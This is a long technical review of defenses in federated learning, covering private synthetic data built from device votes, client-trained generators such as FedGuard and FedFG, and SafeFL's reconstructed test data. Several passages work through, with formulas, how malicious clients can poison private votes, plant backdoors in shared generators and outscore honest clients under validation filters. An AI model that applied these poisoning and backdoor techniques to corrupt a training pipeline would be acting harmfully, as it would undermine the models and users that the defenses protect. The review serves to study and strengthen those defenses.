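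The device then reports its choice as a noisy signal. Apple says the protections are very similar to those for Genmoji, its custom emoji, where a device sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. Over many devices the noise largely cancels out, so Apple learns which messages are popular but not what any one device chose. Apple can use the popular messages as they are or run another round with variations of them. If the tennis message is often chosen, the next round might include one about soccer.

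Apple includes only people who have opted in to Device Analytics, its program for sharing usage data. Apple's privacy page from September 2026 repeats this condition and explains how to turn sharing off. The emails stay on the device, and the reports contain no IP address or account identifier.

The post doesn't give an epsilon or the number of candidates or devices. It is most specific about Genmoji, where Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an older document from the time of iOS 11, gives an epsilon of 4 for emoji and keyboard suggestions and 2 for types of health data, with one or two reports a day. Those values apply to each report, so a phone that reports every day reveals more over time. The 2025 method may use different values.

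Apple says it can use the selected messages to generate training or testing data. It first did so in beta software and planned to improve email summaries next. Neither Apple nor the research papers on similar methods report using such text to score client updates, so the evidence for that use is indirect.

### The research behind the votes

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) lists Apple and Microsoft as adopters of a method called Private Evolution. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for images. For each private image, the algorithm casts a vote for the generated image with the most similar embedding. It adds noise to the vote counts, removes candidates with few votes, and samples from the rest in proportion to their votes. The generator then produces variations of the sampled images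 for the next round.

On CIFAR-10, this needed an epsilon of only 0.67 to produce images of a quality that had previously required an epsilon of 32. The results were weaker on Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images, because the generator had learned from ordinary photographs and votes can only select from what it can produce. A classifier trained on the synthetic tissue images reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method that fine-tuned a model on the private images.

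In that version, one organization holds all the private images. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) moved the voting to clients and applied it to text. The server sends each client the embeddings of up to 2,048 candidates. The client counts how many of its own texts are closest to each candidate, adds a share of the noise, and sends the counts through secure aggregation. After 11 rounds, a language model writes two million more texts in the style of the remaining candidates. This last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only data that are already differentially private.

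Private Evolution discards the losing candidates. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, a method that also learns from some of them. A language model writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts, and every client scores all 18,000 by their average similarity to its own texts. For each prompt, the server pairs the best text with the fifth-best and trains the language model to prefer the best. It uses the fifth-best because the second-best is so close to the best that noise could swap them, and the tenth-best would usually be too poor to teach the model much.

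Both papers trained a language model of 82 million parameters on the synthetic text and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token, a word or part of a word, in clients' real text. In the table, epsilon is 1.29 for the first two rows and 1 for the others.

| Clients' text | No private data | Private federated training | Private Evolution or PrE-Text | POPri | Training without privacy |
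|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs websites | 70.2% | 70.3% | 71.8% | not tested | 73.0% |
| Coding questions | 63.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% | not tested | 68.0% |
| Biology abstracts | 60.6% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 68.4% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

The votes closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between using no private data and training without privacy. This suggests that the votes made the synthetic text more like the clients' text, as validation requires. But the clients were simpler than real phone users. PrE-Text divided most of its texts among 1,250 clients at random, so their data was IID, and POPri treated each abstract or speech as a separate client.

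Voting requires a phone to transfer little data. In PrE-Text, a client downloads about 800,000 numbers per round and uploads 2,048, whereas federated training of the same model would require it to download and upload 82 million each. The difference would be smaller for a model as small as Gboard's early one.

Repeated rounds are harder to arrange because phones are not always available. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with two short exchanges. Each phone first finds which grid cell its text's embedding falls into and reports that cell in encrypted form. For each cell that many phones share, those phones then contribute to a noisy average embedding, which a model converts back into text. The quality was comparable to the best method with all the data in one place, but the design needs two servers that do not collude.

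### What a curious server could learn

The server writes the candidates, so it could include some that reveal whether a particular person had voted. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, tested this at Meta with reviews and tweets. They replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with texts a known user would probably choose, then tried to tell from the noisy totals whether that user had taken part.

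The theoretical epsilon was 1.695. The measured leakage corresponded to an epsilon of about 0.27 with unaltered candidates and 0.68 with the best paraphrases of the user's own texts. It rose to 1.11 only for an artificial user whose texts were random strings. These figures are lower bounds, since a better attack might find more leakage, but they suggest that ordinary text leaks well below the theoretical limit.

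### Randomized response with ten candidates

The noise that hides honest votes can also make dishonest votes count for more. Randomized response, one of the simplest ways to add noise on the phone, shows why. Suppose there are ten candidates. Each phone reports its true choice with probability p and each of the other nine with probability q:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 9), q = 1 / (e^ε + 9)

At an epsilon of 4, a phone reports its true choice with probability 0.86. At an epsilon of 1, that probability falls to 0.23, and the phone reports each of the other candidates with probability 0.085.

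Some reports for a candidate are therefore just noise. If R of n phones report it, the server corrects for this with

estimated votes = (R − n·q) / (p − q)

An honest phone adds one vote to its true choice on average and none to the others. A malicious phone can skip the noise and always report the attacker's candidate, which adds

(1 − q) / (p − q) = 1 + 9 / (e^ε − 1)

votes. That is about 1.2 votes at an epsilon of 4 and 6.2 at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 1, the phone also takes 0.58 votes away from each of the other nine candidates. For d candidates, d − 1 replaces the 9 in these formulas.

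| Epsilon | True choice survives (10 candidates) | Votes per malicious phone (10 candidates) | Votes per malicious phone (2,048 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.2 | 39 |
| 2 | 45% | 2.4 | 321 |
| 1 | 23% | 6.2 | 1,192 |

Stronger local privacy thus gives malicious voters more weight. If epsilon is 1 and 100 of 10,000 phones are malicious, those 100 phones can raise the estimated count for a candidate that nobody else chose to about 624 votes, or 6% of the total. The random error in such an estimate is typically about 190 votes. With more phones, this error shrinks relative to the total, but each malicious phone still counts for 6.2 votes.

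The attacker needs modified software to do this. Someone who only fills a mailbox with fake emails and lets the phone add its noise as usual gets one vote on average.

### How attackers manipulate private votes

Cao, Jia and Gong, two of whom later worked on FLTrust, proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) that this tradeoff holds for randomized response and two other common protocols that are better suited to long lists of candidates. In one of those two, the phone sends a yes-or-no bit for every candidate and flips some at random. A malicious phone then counts for about 2.0 votes at an epsilon of 4 and 3.2 at an epsilon of 1, however many candidates there are, but it can give that many votes to each of several candidates at once.

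In Cao and colleagues' experiments on finding the most popular items, fake users making up 5% of all users pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets. They also tried to detect fake users from unusual patterns in the reports. This removed almost all of the attack's effect on the yes-or-no protocol, but the attack on the third protocol still worked.

A better local protocol can reduce the problem but not remove it. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that every protocol in which phones add their own noise and report without further interaction is open to such attacks. If m of n phones are malicious and there are d candidates, they can shift the estimated shares by roughly

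(m/n) · √d / ε

Attackers who lied about their data but added the noise honestly could shift the results by only m/n. Privacy requires each report to depend very little on the phone's data, so the server has to amplify small differences between reports, which also amplifies the attackers' reports.

Cheu and colleagues suggest verifying that each phone runs the correct software, or using cryptography to get the accuracy of noise added centrally. PrE-Text partly takes the second approach by using secure aggregation. The noise then only has to protect the total, so it can be much smaller. However, the server can't see whether one client has reported a thousand votes for a single candidate. The PrE-Text paper assumes that everyone follows the protocol, as do Bao and colleagues. A real system would need a way to enforce the limit on each client's votes, such as an enclave that checks the votes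 before adding the noise.

An attacker can't put its own text into Apple's dataset because it can only vote for messages that Apple has generated, which makes it hard to plant a particular trigger phrase. It can still distort the mix of topics, for example by promoting messages about sport until few about money remain. Employees who read the resulting messages would find nothing wrong with any individual one. If the attacker then planted a backdoor in sentences about money, the validation set would contain few sentences that could reveal it.

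### What the votes would add to validation

Private votes could show a provider how often people write about subjects that its employees leave out of test sentences. If many phones choose a synthetic message about a hospital appointment, the provider learns, without reading anyone's email, that the topic is common. It can also use the votes to correct the mix of languages and message lengths.

The provider could also use votes to weight sentences it already has. For example, it could send phones the embeddings of 100 sentences written by employees and give more weight to those the phones choose often. This would address the kind of skew that made FLTrust fail, although nobody has tested it.

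The finished text is also easier to manage than samples from users, because staff can read it and the server can reuse it in every training round without further privacy loss. Collecting the votes is compatible with secure aggregation, but scoring individual updates on the text is not.

### Rare users and missing labels

The noise that protects people also hides rare kinds of text. With 10,000 phones, ten candidates and an epsilon of 1, a message that 1% of phones choose gets about 100 votes, which is less than the typical error of 190. At an epsilon of 4, the error is about 15 votes, so the message would stand out. Apple deliberately excludes rare Genmoji terms by requiring each term to have hundreds of users. Bao and colleagues go further, designing their method to avoid producing text close to anything that only a few people wrote.

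This is good for privacy but bad for the dialect writer, and it also leaves out the rare phrases that make good backdoor triggers.

A vote for the closest candidate doesn't show that the candidate resembles the client's own texts. The POPri paper by Hou and colleagues acknowledges that a client whose texts are all in Spanish would still have to vote if the generator wrote only English. The server would count this vote as support for an English message. A "none of these" option would help. Apple's Genmoji polling has one, but Apple's description of the email method doesn't mention one.

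Labels are another problem. A keyboard model predicts the next word, so the words in each sentence serve as its labels, and here a language model wrote those words, not a user. The tennis message may have a realistic topic and length but none of the slang or abbreviations that people type, so a test based on loss could penalize an honest client for learning them.

For other tasks, such as sorting reviews by star rating, the generator can write a text for each label. In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026), a few institutions with enough computing power first fine-tune the generator. The others then vote, but only among candidates with the same label as their own texts. In a simulation with 100 institutions, one of which fine-tuned the generator, the votes raised the accuracy of a rating classifier trained on the synthetic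 reviews from 51% to 61% at an epsilon of 8.

The improvement suggests that votes can remove some texts that don't fit their labels, though nobody checks each text. The method also requires every institution's texts to be labeled already. A hospital may have diagnosis codes for its records, but most people don't label their emails.

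## Generators trained by the clients: FedGuard

Private votes can only select from what the server's generator produces. A client that trains a generator on its own data can supply new examples. In *FedGuard*, Chelli, Prigent and colleagues (2023) use generators of this kind to produce the server's trusted data, with no outside dataset and no central pretraining. (The FedGuard of Jiang and colleagues is a different method.)

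The resulting examples should resemble the clients' data. But the server gets them from the same clients that it is trying to check.

### How the generator works

Each client trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from the code. The autoencoder is "conditional" because both networks also receive the image's label, so the code only needs to represent details the label doesn't specify, such as the slant of a handwritten 4.

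A plain autoencoder is a poor generator because most codes picked at random decode to nonsense. In the variational version, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder works from a random draw within that range. Training also pulls the ranges towards a standard bell curve. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024), in *FedCAM*, give the quantity that training maximizes for an image x with label y:

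E[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y), p(z | y))

Here z is the code, q is the encoder's distribution and p(z | y) is the bell curve. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is 0 when the encoder uses the range μ = 0, σ = 1 for an image, and 3.8 when it reserves the narrow range μ = 2, σ = 0.1. Images with the same label therefore end up sharing one region, and a random draw from the bell curve usually decodes to something plausible. The server can make a 4 without the encoder by drawing a random code, attaching the label 4 and running the decoder.

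### A round of FedGuard

The server sends out the global model and an autoencoder. Each client trains both on its own data and returns its updated model and its decoder. The server uses the decoders to generate labeled images, tests every client's model on them, and averages only the models that reach a certain accuracy.

Chelli and colleagues tested FedGuard with 100 clients. The malicious clients flipped labels, reversed the sign of their updates, added noise, or set all parameters to the same value. FedGuard withstood up to 50% malicious clients in cases where other defenses failed, and it worked from the first round of training. None of these attacks uses a trigger, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

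Chelli and colleagues describe the added communication and computation as adjustable, but Bellafqira and colleagues consider both a serious obstacle to scaling. For small images, the extra upload is modest. A decoder that turns a 20-number code and a digit label into a 28-by-28 image through one layer of 400 units has about 327,000 parameters, or 1.3 megabytes. One hundred clients would upload 131 megabytes per round. Text generators would require a larger upload, since even a small language model with 82 million parameters takes up 328 megabytes.

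A phone would have to train its generator in a single session, on perhaps 400 sentences. Like other defenses that test each client's model separately, FedGuard also conflicts with secure aggregation.

Bellafqira and colleagues avoid the extra work for clients by training one autoencoder on the server. It learns what a normal model's internal activations look like on a set of labeled examples, and the server rejects models whose activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. But those examples have to represent the clients' data, so the provider still needs to find trusted data.

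### When attackers write part of the test

Suppose the server draws ten digits, one of each class, from each of 100 clients' decoders, and 30 of the clients are malicious. Those 30 supply 300 of the 1,000 test images. Each model, honest or malicious, has a 95% chance of giving the answer its owner trained it to give. Three hypothetical attacks have very different results.

| What the 30 attackers do | Honest model's score | Malicious model's score |
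|---|---|---|
| Shift every label by one, in both the model and the decoder | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| Swap only the labels 4 and 9, in both | 89.3% | 81.7% |
| Train the model correctly, but have the decoder produce ten secret patterns that only malicious models recognize | 69.5% | 95.0% |

In the first row, honest models fail on the attackers' 300 images and malicious models fail on the other 700. Honest models score higher as long as attackers supply less than half of the test images, which fits the 50% limit in the experiments.

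The swap leaves a much smaller gap, because the two groups disagree about only 200 of the images. An honest model now needs about 87% accuracy on correctly labeled digits to beat a malicious one. A client with unusual handwriting might reach only 80%. It would then score 75.2% and rank below every attacker.

In the third row, the malicious models score higher than the honest ones. Honest models do no better than chance on the secret patterns, while malicious models lose no accuracy on the ordinary digits. If the server dropped every model below the average score of 77.2%, it would reject all 70 honest clients and keep all 30 attackers, who could also have added a backdoor.

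In general, let m be the share of test images that come from malicious decoders. An honest model scores higher than a malicious one when

(1 − m) · (H₁ − A₁) > m · (A₂ − H₂)

H₁ and A₁ are the accuracies of the honest and the malicious model on images from honest decoders, and H₂ and A₂ are their accuracies on images from malicious ones. If the malicious model does as well as the honest one on ordinary digits, the left side is zero, and any advantage on the attackers' images lets it outscore the honest model. An honest majority therefore protects the server only against attacks that reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary digits. Of the four attacks that Chelli and colleagues tested, only label flipping starts from altered data and so would naturally carry over to the decoder.

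A server could reduce this risk by scoring each model on every decoder's images separately and taking the median. In the third attack, an honest model would get about 95% on 70 decoders and 10% on 30, so its median would be about 95%. The server would no longer reject honest clients, though it would still accept the attackers. This method works less well when clients' data are non-IID, because a decoder whose owner has no 4s can't generate a proper 4.

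Staff could also inspect the generated images for wrong labels and for secret patterns that look like noise. But if a decoder reproduces its owner's photographs, the staff would see private data.

### A poisoned generator of skin images

Other systems merge the clients' generators into one, so a single bad client can affect every image. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, test such an attack on a generative adversarial network, in which a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones and a generator learns to fool it. Clients keep their discriminators private and send only their generators to the server, which averages them.

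Four simulated clients each had 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. One malicious client pasted the same square of random colors, covering 0.39% of the image, into the corner of all its photographs. It otherwise followed the training instructions exactly.

Its discriminator soon learned to classify images without the square as fake. This was so easy that the generator got no useful feedback and its loss rose. Averaging then spread the damage to all the clients. Jin and Li measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones.

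| Training | Distance from real images |
|---|---|
| No attack | 122 |
| Attack, no defense | 394 |
| Attack, server looks for outliers | 132 |
| Attack, clients use a more stable training loss | 110 |
| Attack, both defenses | 103 |

Each client reports its generator's loss to the server. From about the tenth round, the server flags clients whose loss is an outlier. Each time it flags a client, it multiplies that client's weight by 0.9^c, where c is the number of times it has flagged the client so far. After five flags a client has 21% of its original weight, and after ten it has 0.3%, before the server rescales all the weights to add up to one.

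With the more stable loss alone, the square was still visible in some images. It disappeared when Jin and Li used both defenses. They did not report a score for the stable loss without an attack. That score might have been better than 103, so the defenses may not have removed all of the damage.

*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2023), a longer paper by Jin and Li, develops the outlier check into a defense called FedDetect and applies it to generators that produce labeled images, which a validation set needs. Images generated with FedDetect helped train better diagnostic classifiers, while those from an undefended generator helped little.

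FedDetect relies on clients to report their true losses. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware enforces the training procedure and that attackers control only their data. Without such hardware, an attacker could report a normal loss. FedDetect also poses a risk to honest clients. Jin and Li point out that many real medical images contain patches that look like triggers, so a hospital whose camera stamps a mark on every picture might behave like their attacker.

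This attack visibly ruins the images. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a validation set would do better with clean-looking images and a few wrong labels.

### Generated features as evidence about updates

*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) uses a generator that produces image features instead of images. Each client splits its model into an extractor, the early layers that turn an image into a list of features, and a classifier, the later layers that turn those features into an answer. The extractor never leaves the client. The client uploads the classifier and a generator that imitates the extractor's output for each label.

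The generator uses flow matching. In training, the client takes a real list of features h₁ and a list of random numbers h₀, and picks a point on the straight line between them, up to a little added noise:

h_t = t · h₁ + (1 − t) · h₀

A network learns to predict the direction h₁ − h₀ from that point, the time t and the label. To generate features, the server starts from random numbers and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

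The server averages all the generators, draws labeled features from the result, and runs them through every client's classifier. It rejects a client if its predictions are unusually far from the other clients' or if its accuracy is less than half the average. It then averages the remaining clients, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

Wang and colleagues tested FedFG with ten clients. One to three of them were malicious and usually started attacking in round 20. With three attackers and non-IID data, FedFG reached about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks, while taking the median of the updates gave between 18% and 40%. GAN-Filter, whose server trains a generator against the global model, did better when two of the ten clients reversed their updates on non-IID digits, reaching 91.8% to FedFG's 90.2%. But its accuracy fell to chance under an attack that steers the model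 towards a bad target over many rounds.

The circularity remains, because the server averages the malicious generators into the test before it has evaluated any clients. In the first round, three attackers among ten equal clients supply 30% of the averaged generator. After that, the server weights each generator by its client's accuracy in the previous round. If honest classifiers score 90% and malicious ones 10%, the attackers' combined share drops to about 4.5%. The weighting also includes rejected clients, so they still have some influence on the next test.

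That works against crude attackers, whose classifiers give wrong answers. An attacker with an accurate classifier and a corrupted generator would keep its full 30%. Wang and colleagues report one failure, on non-IID digits, when three of ten clients reversed their updates from the first round, before the weights had any clean history. Their convergence proof doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the server correctly separates honest from malicious clients in almost every round.

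Features are also harder to check than images, because an employee can see that a picture of a 4 has the wrong label but can't tell this from a list of numbers. Wang and colleagues present FedFG as a cross-silo method and acknowledge that the added work may be too much for large numbers of clients.

### What a decoder remembers

Bellafqira and colleagues warn that samples from FedGuard's decoders could reveal sensitive information. Suppose a client has only one photograph labeled "Anna". The decoder can reconstruct it perfectly by ignoring the code and outputting that photograph every time it is given the label. The encoder can then use the standard bell curve, which incurs no penalty. Memorizing the photograph is therefore the best solution under the training objective, and the server would get a copy whenever it generated a sample labeled "Anna".

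A decoder trained on twenty photographs of Anna would vary the pose and the light, but it would still generate her face. FedGuard's server receives each decoder separately, so it can also trace the face to the phone's owner. A hospital with one patient who has a rare disease has the same privacy problem.

FedFG leaks less in Wang and colleagues' tests. Two standard attacks that try to reconstruct training images from a client's uploads both recovered little more than noise. This is good evidence that FedFG resists those two attacks, but a better attack might recover more.

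### Generators with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy does set such a limit. In *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via DP-CVAE* (2025), clients convert their images into embeddings with a large pretrained model, then train a small autoencoder on the embeddings with differential privacy. The server merges the clients' decoders into one.

*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for engineers to look for faults in data they cannot see. Its method, DP-FedAvg-GAN, has phones train only the discriminator. The system caps each phone's contribution and adds noise to the total, and the server trains the generator against the resulting discriminator. The generator has no direct access to private data, so the differential privacy guarantee covers every sample it generates. The guarantee protects all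 of a user's data together, rather than each image separately.

In one simulation, a software fault swapped light and dark in some users' images of handwritten characters. Augenstein and colleagues trained one generator on the devices where a classifier worked well and another on those where it did badly. The second generator produced characters with light and dark swapped, which revealed the fault. A provider could similarly use generated samples to find common handwriting styles that are missing from its employees' digits.

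Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, avoid training a generator on private data at all. Their method, FedKT-CSD, uses a public autoencoder that stays fixed. Each client runs its images through the encoder, which turns every image into a code z of 128 numbers, and shortens any code that is too long. For each class, it uploads the number of images, the sum of the codes and the sum of the products z·zᵀ. Secure aggregation adds these up across clients. The server then adds noise and computes

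mean = (sum of z + noise) / n

covariance = (sum of z·zᵀ + noise) / n − mean · meanᵀ

where n is the number of images in the class. These two quantities define a bell curve in 128 dimensions. The server draws as many codes from it as it likes and decodes them into labeled images, at no further cost in privacy.

The sums don't depend on how the data are divided among clients, so non-IID data cause no difficulty. In a ten-class test, a classifier trained only on the generated images got 62% of real photographs right with 20 clients and 61% with 1,000 clients, which had fewer than ten photographs each on average. The upload for ten classes is 328 kilobytes. The default autoencoder is a 1.2-gigabyte download, which is a lot for a phone. A 9-megabyte alternative lowered accuracy on the same photographs from 61% to 49%.

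The images show the colors and textures that separate the classes, but little fine detail. Hoefler and colleagues used them to train models, not to judge client updates, so the images' value for validation is uncertain. An accuracy of 62% suggests that a loss test on them would often penalize honest models.

The privacy guarantee is also weak. The main experiments use an epsilon of 10, which in principle allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. Lowering epsilon to 1 strengthens the guarantee but reduces accuracy to about 25%. The limit applies to single images, so if someone has fifty photographs in a class, their combined epsilon could be as high as 500. The guarantee covers what an image looks like but not which class it belongs to. The server adds the noise after seeing the exact sums, so users have to trust it to add the noise or rely on an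 enclave.

An attacker can also exploit the sums. Suppose honest clients have 900 images of frogs, and one number in their codes averages 1, for a total of 900. A malicious client reports one image and a total of −1,800. The average becomes about −1, which changes every generated frog. The shortening step would prevent this if the malicious client ran it, but secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing that a client skipped it.

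## Data reconstructed from the global model: SafeFL and a data-free generator

FedGuard's clients send the server generators along with their models, but the server already has a global model trained on the clients' data. Two methods from 2025 reconstruct examples from that model and use them to judge updates, without outside data or extra work from the clients. SafeFL uses a series of saved global models, while a method from Uppsala University uses only the latest one.

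### Artificial data that repeat a stretch of training

Dataset distillation means optimizing a few artificial examples so that training on them imitates training on the real data. One form, trajectory matching, starts from an earlier and a later copy of a model trained on the real data. It optimizes the artificial examples so that training the earlier copy on them brings it close to the later one.

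Suppose a model has one parameter w and predicts w·x for an input x. When it trains on an example with the correct answer y, it adds 0.1·(y − w·x)·x to w. The server has saved w = 1 and then w = 2. Training on x = 1, y = 11 produces this change, but so does training on x = 2, y = 7. Artificial data can therefore reproduce a training step without resembling the real data behind it. More saved models narrow the possibilities. If the next saved value is 2.6, the example x = 1, y = 11 no longer fits, because it would move w to 2.9. Only x = 2, y = 7 and its mirror image, x = −2, y = −7, fit both changes.

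SafeFL (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*) uses trajectory matching to reconstruct data from the global model. Unlike FLTrust's root dataset, the reconstructed examples don't have to match the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them.

SafeFL spends its first 25 or 30 rounds, depending on the dataset, collecting global models. The server has no test data yet, so in each of these rounds it groups the clients' models using K-means clustering, averages only the models in the largest cluster, and saves the result. This assumes that most clients are honest and that their models resemble each other.

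The server then creates 100 artificial examples, with inputs X and labels Y. It picks an early saved model w_a at random, trains a copy of it on these examples for 15 steps, and compares the result, ŵ, with the model from 15 rounds later. The objective is to find the X and Y that minimize

|ŵ − w_(a+15)|², where ŵ is w_a after 15 training steps on X and Y

The server adjusts the inputs and labels slightly to reduce this distance, then repeats the process with another randomly chosen starting model, for a total of 5,000 to 10,000 repetitions. The 25 saved models give only ten pairs. The server runs this whole procedure once and keeps the same 100 examples for the rest of training, which lasts 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

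### Two rules for rejecting clients

In each later round, the server measures the loss l_i of every client's model on the artificial examples. A version called SafeFL-ML accepts client i if

l_i ≤ median(l_1, …, l_n)

and gives it the weight (1/l_i) / (1/l_1 + … + 1/l_n). As printed, this sum includes the rejected clients, so the accepted weights add up to less than 1 and the averaged model would shrink in every round. The formula makes sense only if the sum covers just the accepted clients.

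The other version, SafeFL-CL, groups the losses with mean-shift, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It accepts client i if

l_i is in the largest cluster of l_1, …, l_n

and averages the accepted models.

For example, suppose seven honest clients have losses of 0.40, 0.42, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50, and three malicious clients have losses of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4. The median is 0.47, so SafeFL-ML rejects the three malicious clients and the two honest clients above the median. SafeFL-CL keeps all seven honest clients if the algorithm puts them in one group. Dou and colleagues introduced the clustering version because the median rule rejects half of the clients even when none are malicious.

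### SafeFL's results

The experiments used 100 clients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, 300 for handwritten characters and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. By default, all clients took part in every round, and 30% of them attacked each time. Detection accuracy is the share of clients that the server correctly classified as honest or malicious. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

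| Attack | Detection accuracy, FLTrust | Detection accuracy, SafeFL-CL | Model accuracy, FLTrust | Model accuracy, SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.00 | 81% | 84% |
| Trim | 0.85 | 1.00 | 74% | 81% |
| Scaling | 0.75 | 1.00 | 62% | 79% |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.80 | 1.00 | 78% | 82% |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.95 | 62% | 80% |

The Trim attack lowers accuracy by exploiting the median and trimmed mean. The scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the malicious updates. The distributed attack splits a backdoor's trigger among four groups of clients. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the server's defense and every honest client's model.

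SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy was still at least 0.92 against all six of the paper's main attacks when each client had only three of the ten classes. With one or two classes per client, training failed even without attackers. The number of artificial examples had a larger effect on detection accuracy, which rose from 0.72 to 0.98 against a mixture of Trim and distributed backdoor attackers when the number increased from 10 to 150.

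The clustering algorithm also made a large difference. Under the Trim attack, using mean-shift instead of K-means in the opening rounds lowered detection accuracy from 1.00 to 0.79. An operator without labeled attackers to test on would have trouble choosing an algorithm.

Some of the published numbers can't be right as described. SafeFL-ML flags the half of the clients above the median in every round, so its detection accuracy without attackers should be about 0.5, but Dou and colleagues report 0.94. With 30% attackers, it would wrongly flag at least 20 of every 100 clients, which limits its accuracy to 0.80, but the reported values on CIFAR-10 are 0.89 to 0.95. The false positive and false negative columns also fit the detection accuracies only if they are swapped. If they are, SafeFL-CL missed 3% of the attackers in the adaptive test and rejected 6% of the honest clients.

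It is also unclear how 100 examples made without a trigger can reveal a backdoor. In the scaling and distributed attacks, the malicious clients enlarge their updates, which could raise the loss on almost any data. But SafeFL-CL also had a detection accuracy of at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10 against three subtler backdoor attacks. Dou and colleagues observe that malicious models have higher losses on the artificial data, but don't explain why this should hold for a backdoor that doesn't change predictions on ordinary inputs.

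### Conflicting results for FLTrust

In Dou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the scaling attack had a 45% success rate against FLTrust, compared with the 2% that Cao and colleagues reported in the original FLTrust paper.

Dou and colleagues used a larger share of attackers, 30% rather than 20%, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. When they varied the share, FLTrust's detection accuracy under the scaling attack was no better at 20% than at 30%. The root datasets may have differed too. Cao and colleagues used 100 examples drawn from the clients' own data, whereas Dou and colleagues don't say how many they used. Their root dataset probably wasn't badly skewed, since FLTrust reached 81% accuracy when nobody attacked.

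A difference in the code could also be responsible. Dou and colleagues describe FLTrust as a detector that accepts any client whose update points in broadly the same direction as the server's. Their description omits the step that rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update, which is FLTrust's main protection against enlarged updates.

Suppose nine honest updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, and a backdoored update has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2. With FLTrust's weights and rescaling, the backdoored update contributes about 4% of the total length in the average. If the server instead accepts every update with a positive cosine and averages them without weighting or rescaling, the backdoored update contributes 53%. The paper doesn't say which version Dou and colleagues ran. The attack's success rate against FLTrust was only 3% on MNIST, so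 whatever the problem was, it didn't affect every dataset. SafeFL's advantage over FLTrust remains uncertain until someone runs both defenses with the original FLTrust code and the same root dataset.

### A generator that never sees a real image

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) reconstruct test data from a single global model. They train a generative adversarial network with the global model, its parameters frozen, as the discriminator. The server uses no real images.

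The generator G receives random numbers z and an intended label y, and produces an image. Training minimizes the average of

−ln p_w(y | G(z, y))

where p_w is the probability that the global model w gives to the intended label. If the label is "frog" and the global model gives that answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. Any image that the global model classifies as a frog will do, even if a person would see only noise. Zafar and colleagues consider this an advantage. They want images spread along the boundaries between classes, where poisoning should change the model's answers.

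The server trains the generator in every round on the global model that it has just sent out. It then generates an equal number of images for each class and measures every returned model's accuracy or loss on them. It can filter the clients in three ways:

- It accepts scores above a fixed threshold.
- It accepts scores above the average for the round.
- It divides the scores into two clusters and accepts the cluster that contains the best client.

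In the experiments, the server drew ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. Attackers sent random noise, trained on labels shifted by one class, reversed their updates, or used IPM, one of the attacks in the SD-CSFL tests. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients.

| Clients' data | Attack | Plain averaging | Geometric median | Average-score filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
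| Nearly IID | Random noise | 11% | 13% | 87% |
| Nearly IID | Shifted labels | 60% | 86% | 87% |
| Nearly IID | Reversed updates | 10% | 76% | 88% |
| Nearly IID | IPM | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| Very non-IID | Random noise | 12% | 12% | 67% |
| Very non-IID | Shifted labels | 33% | 42% | 62% |
| Very non-IID | Reversed updates | 10% | 32% | 41% |
| Very non-IID | IPM | 10% | 10% | 67% |

Part of the filter's advantage comes from the fact that each round includes few clients. When 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, attackers have a majority in about 4% of rounds, or about eight of the 200. The geometric median fails in those rounds, but a filter based on test scores can still work.

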